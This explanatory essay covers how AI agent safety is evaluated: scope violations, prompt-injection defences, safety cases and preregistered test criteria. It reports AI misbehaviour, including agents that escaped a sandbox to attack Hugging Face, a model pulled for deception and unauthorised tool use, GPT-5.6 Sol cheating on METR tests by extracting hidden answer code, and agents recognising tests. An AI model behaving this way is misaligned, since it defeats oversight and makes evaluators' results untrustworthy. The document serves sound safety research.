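Suppose design A completes 80 percent of tasks and leaves its scope in 2 percent of runs, while design B completes 60 percent of tasks and leaves its scope in 0.5 percent of runs. Over 1,000 runs of one task each, choosing A means accepting 15 more scope violations in return for 200 more completed tasks.

Let *k* be the number of completed tasks that would make up for one violation. If an unfinished task costs nothing, the two designs are worth:

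A = 800 − 20*k*, and B = 600 − 5*k*

The two designs are equally valuable when *k* is 200/15, or about 13.3. If a typical violation is a stray temporary file, *k* might be 1, which would make A better. If a typical violation is the deletion of a set of customer records, *k* might be 50, which would make B better. Above 120, even B has negative value, so the developer shouldn't use either.

A developer who doesn't want to assign a weight to violations can set a limit instead, but the choice of limit also determines which design is selected. A rule that picks the most useful design with violations below 1 percent selects B, while one that picks the safest design that completes at least 75 percent of tasks selects A. Both rules sound reasonable, so the developer has to state the value of *k*, or the limit, before the test. Even the safer design does not meet the limit of 1 violation in 1,000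 runs set earlier for the scope claim.

Sometimes one design is both safer and more useful than another. *CT0* (2026) reports AgentDojo tests in which an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The samples are too small to show that the second guard stops more attacks than the first, but its advantage in completed tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

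Violations are rare, so differences in safety take more runs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 2 and 0.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about 860 independent runs of each design. Detecting the difference between task success rates of 80 and 60 percent takes only about 80 runs of each. An experiment with 100 runs per design would probably detect B's lower task success but miss its lower violation rate.

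### Making the comparison fair

A design can look safe because it makes the agent less capable. An agent that can't finish the user's task often can't finish the attacker's either. *MetaPermit* (2026) therefore classifies each attacked run by both outcomes. In its tests, much of CaMeL's protection came from "Secure-Unusable" runs, in which both the attack and the user's task failed. Researchers should report these runs separately. They should also use the same model in every arm and repeat the experiment with several models, since the Peters-Gill results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 would support different decisions.

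Unequal tuning is harder to rule out. *MetaPermit* covers 5,581 Secure-Unusable runs of CaMeL, and in 4,706 of them the agent made at most two tool calls before it stopped. The tests used every defence out of the box with one model, which disadvantages a design that needs careful setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues added descriptions of what each tool returns, because CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any output. Adaptation can also change the design itself. *INFUSE* (2026) reports no measurable security gain from a "CaMeL-style" control, but it tested a simplified version for agents that issue free-form commands. The paper limits its conclusion to that version. A fair study would put the same effort into tuning each design on practice tasks, then freeze the settings before the real test.

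Researchers should also try to equalise the designs' use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares two defended agents that were about equally useful, but one added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token use and the other added 29.6 times. If researchers can't equalise token use, they should report it beside the other results.

The choice of attack can also favour one arm. Li and colleagues used one standard attack by default, which presents the malicious instruction as an important message. An attack developed against undefended agents may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adapted it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers who train against a particular defended system can find many more weaknesses. Evaluators can correct for this by giving each arm its own attacker, with the same budget and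 full knowledge of the design, and reporting the most successful attack on each.

Finally, researchers often test their own designs. The new designs in *SecureClaw* and in Garby and colleagues' paper each completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies on. The new designs may well be more useful, but their makers also knew best how to configure them. Li and colleagues include makers of two of the defences they compare, DRIFT and PIGuard. DRIFT kept more of GPT-4o's usefulness than the other system-level defences. PIGuard did badly, and reporting that result makes favouritism less likely.

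The makers of each design could approve its settings and let an outside team run the test. Scorers shouldn't know which design produced an answer. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold from answers before a language model judged them. He also disclosed that the test software was built mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The drop with the third scaffold remained when he excluded Opus, but he asked for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

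## The case for structured safety arguments

Suppose the developer of the payments agent has 3,000 clean test runs, a proof about the permission checker, regression tests built from past incidents, and an experiment in which a rival design left its scope more often. None of these results shows that the agent will stay within its scope in use. The runs cover only the tested tasks, the proof only the checker, and the regression tests only old failures, while the experiment shows only that another design is worse. Somebody has to explain how the results together support the claim, and how the claim could still be false even if they all hold.

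A safety case is a written version of that explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that its conclusion must be about an outcome, that the system is safe enough. Listing the tests a developer ran or the good practices it followed does not yet make a safety case. The developer has the burden of proof, since reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

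The best reason to write out a safety argument is to expose missing steps. A reader can easily overlook an unchecked assumption in a long collection of test results, but it should appear in a safety case as a claim without supporting evidence.

Safety frameworks often don't explain why a model below their thresholds is safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues would require a developer's safety case to explain this, as well as show that the model is below every threshold.

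### Origins in industrial accidents

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Regulators had previously prescribed rules. Now they set goals, and operators chose how to meet them and defended their choice. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

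Regulators left the means open because operators understood their own technology better, and because fixed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry. Both reasons apply to AI, but a developer who is free to choose the argument can choose one that its system already satisfies. One compromise is to set the criteria for each piece of evidence in advance, as with the 3,000-run rule, and leave the argument connecting the evidence open to revision.

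### A safety case for the scope claim

A safety case starts with a top claim and the conditions of use under which it is supposed to hold. The developer breaks the top claim into supporting claims and argues that they are jointly sufficient. Evidence, such as test results or proofs, supports the lowest claims. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from one to another.

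Here is a short safety case for the payments agent, using the literal definition of scope and invented results:

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Maintenance jobs on the payments program, with the permission checker running | |
| Top claim | The agent attempts or completes an out-of-scope action in fewer than 1 run in 1,000 | The three claims below |
| Claim 1 | The agent stays below that rate on the test jobs | 3,000 test runs with no violations |
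| Claim 2 | The logs show every out-of-scope action | A proof that the checker logs every request it receives, and an inspection that found no other route to the tools |
| Claim 3 | The test jobs resemble the agent's real work | A comparison with a year of job requests, and regression tests from past incidents |
| Argument | If the agent rarely strays on realistic jobs, and the logs miss nothing, it will rarely stray at work | |
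| Defeater A | A link in the payments folder leads to a file elsewhere, so the log shows edits to that file as edits inside the folder | |
| Defeater B | In 400 of the 3,000 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning mentions that the job may be a test | |

Defeater A is a reason to doubt the evidence for claim 2. Reviewers can settle it with the logs they already have by checking which runs made edits through the link. If none did, the count of zero violations stands, and the developer only has to repair the checker. If seven or more runs did, the pass becomes a fail under the decision rule.

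Defeater B is compatible with all three supporting claims: the agent stayed within its scope on the test jobs, the logs are complete, and the jobs are realistic. But these claims don't establish the top claim, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. Setting aside the 400 suspicious runs doesn't solve the problem. An agent that strays at exactly the tolerated rate would have about a 7 percent chance of getting through the other 2,600 without a violation, up from just under 5 percent in the original test of 3,000. The agent may also have recognised the test in some of those 2,600 runs without mentioning it.

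Defeater B therefore overturns the conclusion unless the developer can support a fourth claim, that the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested. The argument always depended on this claim, but the three existing claims looked sufficient until somebody asked how they could all be true and the conclusion still be false.

Overturning the conclusion removes its support, but the agent may still be well behaved. Part of the developer's case also still holds. Once the link is repaired, the checker will block any action outside the permitted set, however the agent behaves when nobody is testing it. That supports a weaker claim about completed actions, which might be enough to justify using the agent in a folder with no customer records.

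### Three proposals for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expect developers to need different arguments as models become more capable. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried (an inability argument). For a much more capable model, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause it.

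One sketch of an inability argument covers a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. The risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer consults experts to set "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, then uses evaluations and outside testers' reports to argue that the model crosses none of them. The evaluations include a margin for further training and for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding. Once progress has used up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

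Buhl and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound. The expiry condition is worth copying because outsiders can check whether it has been met. The numerical limit is less useful because none of the evidence in the sketch could establish a probability anywhere near that small.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 template applies an inability argument to cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the template places evidence directly under this claim without an argument to connect them. The missing argument would have to defend the assumption that a model capable of a novel attack would also do well on the hacking exercises, which is an instance of the assumption about proxy tasks that Barnett and Thiergart identified.

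The BIG argument comes from the University of York, and its name stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues think that work on frontier AI concentrates too much on models in isolation. Their safety case covers the whole system in which a model operates and has four parts:

- The ethics argument weighs safety against values such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy, and explains why the people affected could accept the trade-offs.
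- The system argument covers the hazards of the wider system and the controls on them, such as monitoring, backup components and human oversight.
- The argument for purpose-specific models justifies the training and test data of a model with one job, such as recognising pedestrians.
- The argument for general-purpose models covers dangerous capabilities and guardrails, with evidence from evaluations, audits and attempts to break the safeguards.

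An inability argument fits almost entirely into the last part. For the payments agent, the system argument would also need to cover who holds the passwords and whether staff can restore deleted records. The ethics argument would need to cover whether logging every action exposes customers' data to reviewers.

Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own. In their example, knowledge about biological weapons becomes dangerous only when a hostile person with the necessary resources uses it. The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this view. No hostile user directed the agents, but they needed tools, a way out of the sandbox and inactive monitors, all of which belong in the system argument.

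### What the York critics find missing

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Researchers often justify safety cases by citing their history in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If the AI versions leave out the techniques those industries rely on, that history is no reason to trust them. Ibrahim Habli is an author of both this critique and the BIG argument, so the critique is partly an argument for York's own approach.

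Their main complaint is that the AI sketches start too late and stop too early. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike tests and the like are only one part of the case. In most AI sketches, the argument for releasing a finished model is that evaluators found nothing wrong with it. These sketches contain little about earlier decisions, such as whether to filter weapons information out of the training data or whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read. They also give little detail on what the developer should do between releasing the model and retiring it.

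Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. Feakins and colleagues think these arguments matter more as capabilities rise, because careless organisations can do more damage with a powerful system that nobody fully understands. They also oppose a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, since a safety case depends on fitting the argument to the system.

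AI researchers haven't settled what counts as a hazard either. One influential paper defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal that a model picked up in training is a hazard from the start or only when somebody can foresee damage on that scale, and who decides.

In established practice, engineers record each hazard in a log and try to eliminate it. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, and a designated risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulators expect this risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to follow the same steps, but concede that developers lack the industry standards that engineers in other fields use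 to derive safety requirements.

Their own case study uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects goals to the strategies and evidence that support them. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events appear below it. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals by behaving well during training. The other is the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the diagram has separate goals for controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, each with its own evidence. An evaluation of the finished model would be only one piece of that evidence.

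They also work through the weapons risk step by step. The training data contain weapons information and are too vast for the developer to remove all of it. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but some users will still get round the refusals. The developer then adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner must decide whether to accept the remaining risk and side effects such as sycophancy, which training on human feedback can increase.

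The case study is more convincing as a guide to when developers should act than as an argument that any system is safe. Its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it doesn't show that any particular system meets the top goal. That goal includes no probability, so it is harder to test than the 1 in 10 million limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. In the weapons example, both safeguards rely on training the same model, so one clever prompt might defeat both.

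### OpenAI's guidelines for training

With OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, a leading developer extended the idea to training, one of the stages that the York critics thought AI researchers had neglected. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results.)

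That week, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse on "scope authorization". It would proceed without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when that might be unsafe, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

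The first of the guidelines' three parts, on technical safeguards, covers alignment, containment and monitoring, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. People and AI agents review the training data for tasks that reward cheating. Developers track whether models recognise tests, and they set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders don't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earned rewards for its reasoning might learn to disguise it. Developers also use versions of the model saved during training to attack their own sandboxes, and they store agents' logs in a form nobody can alter.

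The most testable requirement in the guidelines is that a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI had no such criterion when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The second part concerns how people make decisions, which Bu Shuqing describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for weaknesses in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report on the findings. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

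The third part covers investigations of serious misalignment incidents. Researchers look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI publishes the findings afterwards and informs affected outsiders "as soon as possible", which is weaker than the fixed deadline the Medicare case calls for.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover internal or external deployment. Most of them prescribe good practices. Under Buhl and colleagues' definition, following those practices would amount to a safety case only if the developer also argued that they make the risk acceptable.

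Similarly, Zvi would welcome full implementation but doesn't think it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Such attempts already count as incidents under the scope claim.

In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* already has some of the structure of a safety case because it numbers its claims.

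### Confirmation bias

People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this objection to safety cases in 2011. Buhl and colleagues cite her among critics who think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because adequate ones are very difficult to write and review.

The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe after some thirty years of service and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can degenerate like this when their writers don't adopt the right mindset. That is a weak defence of safety cases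 as a regulatory tool, because regulators need a method that also works on companies with the wrong mindset.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a related criticism of safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the complaint about evidence but not the one about bias, since a team can spend years collecting only favourable results.

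Looking for defeaters is a better answer because it gives somebody the job of finding out how the conclusion could be wrong. A team asked only to support the scope claim could have stopped after three claims, whereas a reviewer looking for defeaters had cause to check the agent's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. OpenAI's dissent report assigns this job to a named person, but the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. A dissent report will also have little effect if the training team can answer a serious objection with just a reassuring paragraph. A stricter rule would block the run until the team produced evidence against the defeater or narrowed the claim.

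Another option is a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is too dangerous to deploy. Feakins and colleagues are unenthusiastic about risk cases because safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected them. But Feakins and colleagues also point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so their rejection is not much evidence against using the two together.

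OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. In November it signed agreements with four organisations whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who complains that their access falls short of what the company's chief executive had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

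1. Training did not give models an incentive for such subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke it do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If models can hide their reasoning, detecting no attempts is weak evidence that they made none. Apollo could therefore find a defeater for the third claim without discovering any attempts.

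There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Neither practitioners' approval nor this level of use shows that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

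Better evidence is hard to get because disasters are rare and industries usually change many things after one. Suppose an industry has had one disaster every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a disaster would rise only from 37 to 61 percent, so a disaster-free decade would be weak evidence that the safety cases had helped.

Researchers could learn more quickly by planting errors in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. They could require a random half of the reviewers to list defeaters before giving a verdict. If those reviewers found no more of the planted errors than the others, the best reply to Leveson would be much weaker.

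## The case for preregistering criteria

People who want a system to pass can find reasons in the results to pass it, even if they are trying to be fair. Suppose the payments agent passes only if at most one run contains an out-of-scope action, and an evaluator finds four such runs and looks closely at them. In one, the test server had crashed a minute earlier. In another, the instructions were ambiguous. In a third, the agent only listed the names of some files. Each is a fair reason to leave the run out, and without those three the agent passes. But the evaluator never checked the clean runs for crashes or ambiguous instructions. Some of them may be clean only because the server crashed before the agent met an obstacle.

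An evaluator who chooses the metric, threshold or number of runs after seeing the results can greatly increase the chance of a wrong verdict. Suppose a test would wrongly pass an agent 5 percent of the time. If the developer can report the most favourable of five such independent tests, the chance of a wrong pass is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent.

Preregistration fixes these choices by recording them before the test. It also separates confirmatory analysis, which evaluators planned before they saw the data, from exploratory analysis, which they devised afterwards. Evaluators can do as much exploratory analysis as they like, provided they label it.

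### Three scores for one model

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half its attempts. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

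The result depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure keeps the score close to what METR wanted to measure, but it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success makes sense if the concern is what the model can achieve by any means. Discarding the runs neither penalizes nor credits cheating, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

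The choice can also change what people conclude about the model. At 11.3 hours, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model above 48 hours, the developer could have avoided them by choosing METR's standard rule after the test.

METR already had a standard rule, published all three figures and considered none robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Registering the rule would have settled which figure counted, but it would not have made that figure reliable. An evaluator could also register a condition for reliability, for example that the result is inconclusive if reasonable ways of scoring cheating produce figures that differ by more than a factor of two.

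The scope claim needs its own rule for runs that use a method the task forbids. Using such a method is an out-of-scope action, so a run that counts as a success in a test of ability could count as a violation in a test of scope.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have preregistered trials for decades. The best-known evidence that preregistration matters comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a treatment worked. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8 percent) did.

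Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name their primary outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, they found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

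That explanation is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. The share of trials using placebos barely changed (60 percent before and 64 percent after), so Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective ones instead. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials.

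Their tables suggest another possibility. About half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while only four of the later ones did. The rest mostly counted events such as heart attacks and deaths, and preventing those is harder than lowering blood pressure. Null results are also common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

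Kaplan and Irvin state that their study doesn't support a causal conclusion. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would provide better evidence, and randomly assigning research teams to register would be better still.

Preregistration also works only if someone compares the plan with the final report. *Preregistration Works*, a study of animal research, credits preregistration with better reporting and sounder methods but warns that undisclosed departures from the plan remain common.

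### PREP-Eval

AI evaluators who want to preregister a test can follow a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. It has six phases, with registration at the end of the third. For the scope claim, they would work like this:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team separates the purpose of the project from the technical objective. The purpose might be to decide whether the agent can work on the payments program, and the objective to estimate how often it leaves its scope. The team also lists its resources and constraints, and plans for problems such as an inconclusive result.
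2. **Evaluation design.** The team compares existing methods, chooses one and justifies the choice on grounds other than popularity. It also specifies the analysis, including the main number that the evaluation will produce. Even people who attack a system to find its weaknesses should aim for an estimate of risk, according to Carro and colleagues, rather than as many problems as possible.
3. **Project plan.** The team writes a schedule, asks for comments, and submits the plan to a repository that records the date. The registration can be public or private. A public one makes it harder to pass off a finished study as a new plan, because reviewers may ask for changes that a finished study can't make.
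4. **Data collection.** The team tries out the test on a small sample, fixes any problems, records the changes and then runs the full test. For the scope claim, the trial runs shouldn't count towards the final total, because the team may have changed the test in response to them.
5. **Data analysis.** The team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis, and checks its assumptions and any unusual results.
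6. **Conclusions and review.** The team compares the findings with the criteria from the first phase, explains every departure from the plan, and files the final report with the original registration.

The fifth phase lets evaluators change the planned analysis after looking at the data, provided they document the change. That is risky, because even a documented change can happen to suit them. Running the planned analysis first and exploring afterwards would be safer.

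PREP-Eval also gives little guidance on deciding whether to deploy a system. Carro and colleagues explain that the decision depends too much on context, since an error rate of 1 percent may be acceptable for an image classifier but catastrophic for a self-driving car. A developer using PREP-Eval therefore has to specify what action each result will trigger.

Carro and colleagues don't recommend the protocol for evaluations with very short timelines, purely exploratory work, or routine tests with standard criteria. They designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams. Their six worked examples are five published studies that they fitted to the protocol afterwards and one hypothetical case, so there is not yet evidence that teams using it produce better evaluations. But they note that the UK AI Security Institute has reported using preregistration to speed up its work while maintaining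 quality.

### A registration for the scope claim

Here is a completed registration for the payments agent, with invented details. The developer wants to try the agent in a folder without customer records, so the limit is 1 run in 100 rather than the 1 in 1,000 used earlier for a full release.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Build 4.2 of the agent, with its model, instructions and tools frozen and the permission checker running |
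| Claim | The agent attempts or completes an out-of-scope action in fewer than 1 run in 100 |
| Tasks | 473 different maintenance jobs, one run each, drawn at random from past job requests in which something blocked the permitted route; none used in development |
| Violation | Literal count: any request outside the attached list of permitted actions. Intent count: any action that two reviewers agree the person who set the job would object to, with a third reviewer to settle disagreements. The worse verdict decides |
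| Exclusions | Only runs in which the test server fails before the agent's first action. The next job on a reserve list replaces each one |
| Sample size | 473 runs, with no early stopping and no extension |
| Decision rule | Pass at 0 or 1 runs with a violation, fail at 10 or more, otherwise inconclusive |
| If it passes | Start a one-month trial in a folder without customer records |
| If it is inconclusive | No trial. Change the agent, then register a new test with new jobs |
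| If it fails | Withdraw this version and investigate every violation |

The exclusion rule applies only before the agent's first action because the agent could cause a later crash itself. The rule would also have stopped the evaluator in the opening example from dropping three of the four bad runs. Runs in which the agent seems to recognise the test still count, and the developer also reports them separately.

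The number of allowed failures affects how often a good agent passes. A test of 299 runs with no failures allowed was enough earlier to reject a rate of 1 percent. Suppose the agent's true rate is much lower, at 0.2 percent. Its chance of getting through all 299 runs without a violation is

0.998^299 ≈ 0.55

so an agent five times better than the limit would miss the pass mark almost half the time. In the 473-run test, it can pass with no violations or with one:

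0.998^473 + 473 × 0.002 × 0.998^472 ≈ 0.39 + 0.37 ≈ 0.76

The extra runs help the good agent without helping a bad one:

| Runs | Violations allowed | Chance that a 0.2 percent agent passes | Chance that a 1 percent agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | Just under 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | Just under 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | Just under 5% |

These figures hold only if the developer chooses a row before the test. If the developer extends a 299-run test to 473 runs after one violation, an agent with a true violation rate of 1 percent can pass in two ways. It can have no violations in the first 299 runs (5.0 percent), or one violation in those runs and none in the next 174 (2.6 percent). Its chance of passing therefore rises from 5.0 percent to about 7.6 percent.

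The inconclusive range is deliberately wide so that a "fail" is good evidence that the agent is over the limit. An agent that strays in exactly 1 percent of runs would fail only about 2 percent of the time, while one that strays in 3 percent would fail about 90 percent of the time. A developer who wants fewer inconclusive results needs more runs.

### A registered result and a later estimate

A large trial of biological uplift shows why a preregistered result and a later one deserve different weight. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to language models and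 the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone.

Before the participants started, the researchers registered their primary endpoint as the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The registered result therefore shows no sign of uplift.

The trial's null result is weak evidence that language models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40 percent with language models and 19 percent without them. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

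After seeing how little they could learn from the primary endpoint, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). That range is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or a slight disadvantage.

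The pooled estimate uses more of the data, so it may well be closer to the truth. But it is less convincing as a test result because readers can't know what other analyses the researchers would have tried if this one had shown nothing. By contrast, they committed to the primary endpoint before they knew which group it would favour. Hong and colleagues label the pooled analysis post hoc and report that alternative models gave broadly similar results, which makes the estimate more credible. The figure of 1.4 is most useful for planning the next trial, where researchers could register a pooled measure as the primary endpoint.

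The trial also shows how excluding participants can change whether a result is significant. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. If language models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise about 5.9 percent of the time, just over the usual 5 percent limit for significance. Leaving out the 25 people with poor attendance changes the success rates to 79.7 and 62.5 percent and lowers that probability to 2.5 percent, which is significant. Hong and colleagues based their main analysis on everyone who had joined, so the results from the smaller group could only provide supporting evidence.

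The researchers changed the registered plan in two ways. They replaced the statistical test with one better suited to small numbers, and they cut the yield required for success in the virus task to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made both changes before the people analysing the data knew who had used language models, which made it hard to favour either group. The published paper explains both changes.

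The wording of the criterion would have mattered even more. The models would pass under the ten-point limit on uplift suggested earlier, because the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the difference in completion rates works out at about seven points. A developer might instead have promised that models would no more than double the chance of success. The result would then be inconclusive, because the interval for the ratio of completion rates extends to 2.62. Both promises sound reasonable beforehand, and a developer who chose between them after seeing the results could choose the verdict. Either verdict would apply only to the models of mid-2025.

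### How many evaluators preregister

Few AI evaluators seem to preregister, but a striking statistic about this is easy to misread. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records on 635 benchmarks into a common format that includes a field for preregistration. A funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, reports that this field was filled for 0.0 percent of the benchmarks. A single filled field would have rounded to 0.2 percent, so the field must have been empty for all of them.

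Because the preregistration field is empty in every record, someone who looks up a benchmark in these records can't find out whether anyone fixed the criteria in advance. Some evaluations may still have been preregistered. The field is new, and Reuel and colleagues fill most of their fields automatically from catalogues, model repositories and published papers, which rarely include a registration. They leave commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems, to which a card can link. Most other fields are empty too, and the median benchmark has only 10.7 percent of its documentation complete.

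The Manifund appeal describes a smaller, more informative survey. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed programme for testing AI applications, asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The appeal's author read all 29 published case studies from 2025 and 2026 and could work out the decision rule in only three. Only one gave an explicit numerical threshold. The author is raising money for a tool to record such thresholds and so has an interest in finding them missing, but has published the findings for each document. Some participants may have fixed a threshold without publishing it, and one assurance firm told the author that its assessment plans fix the criteria before testing.

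More people are now asking for preregistration. According to the same appeal, a proposal for auditing frontier developers recommends it, and draft guidance from NIST compares documenting criteria in advance to preregistration.

### What a timestamp proves

PRML, the tool that the Manifund author wants to fund, lets an evaluator prove, without relying on anyone's word, when a criterion existed. The evaluator writes nine fields, including the metric, threshold and dataset, into a file with a standard layout. A program then computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every character in the file. If someone later changes the threshold from 1 percent to 2 percent, the hash no longer matches. An independent authority signs the hash with the date and time, and anyone who has the file can check it offline.

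An evaluator can publish the hash and keep the file private until the test is over. In that case, the file should include some random text, because otherwise an outsider who knows the other fields could try likely thresholds until the hash matches.

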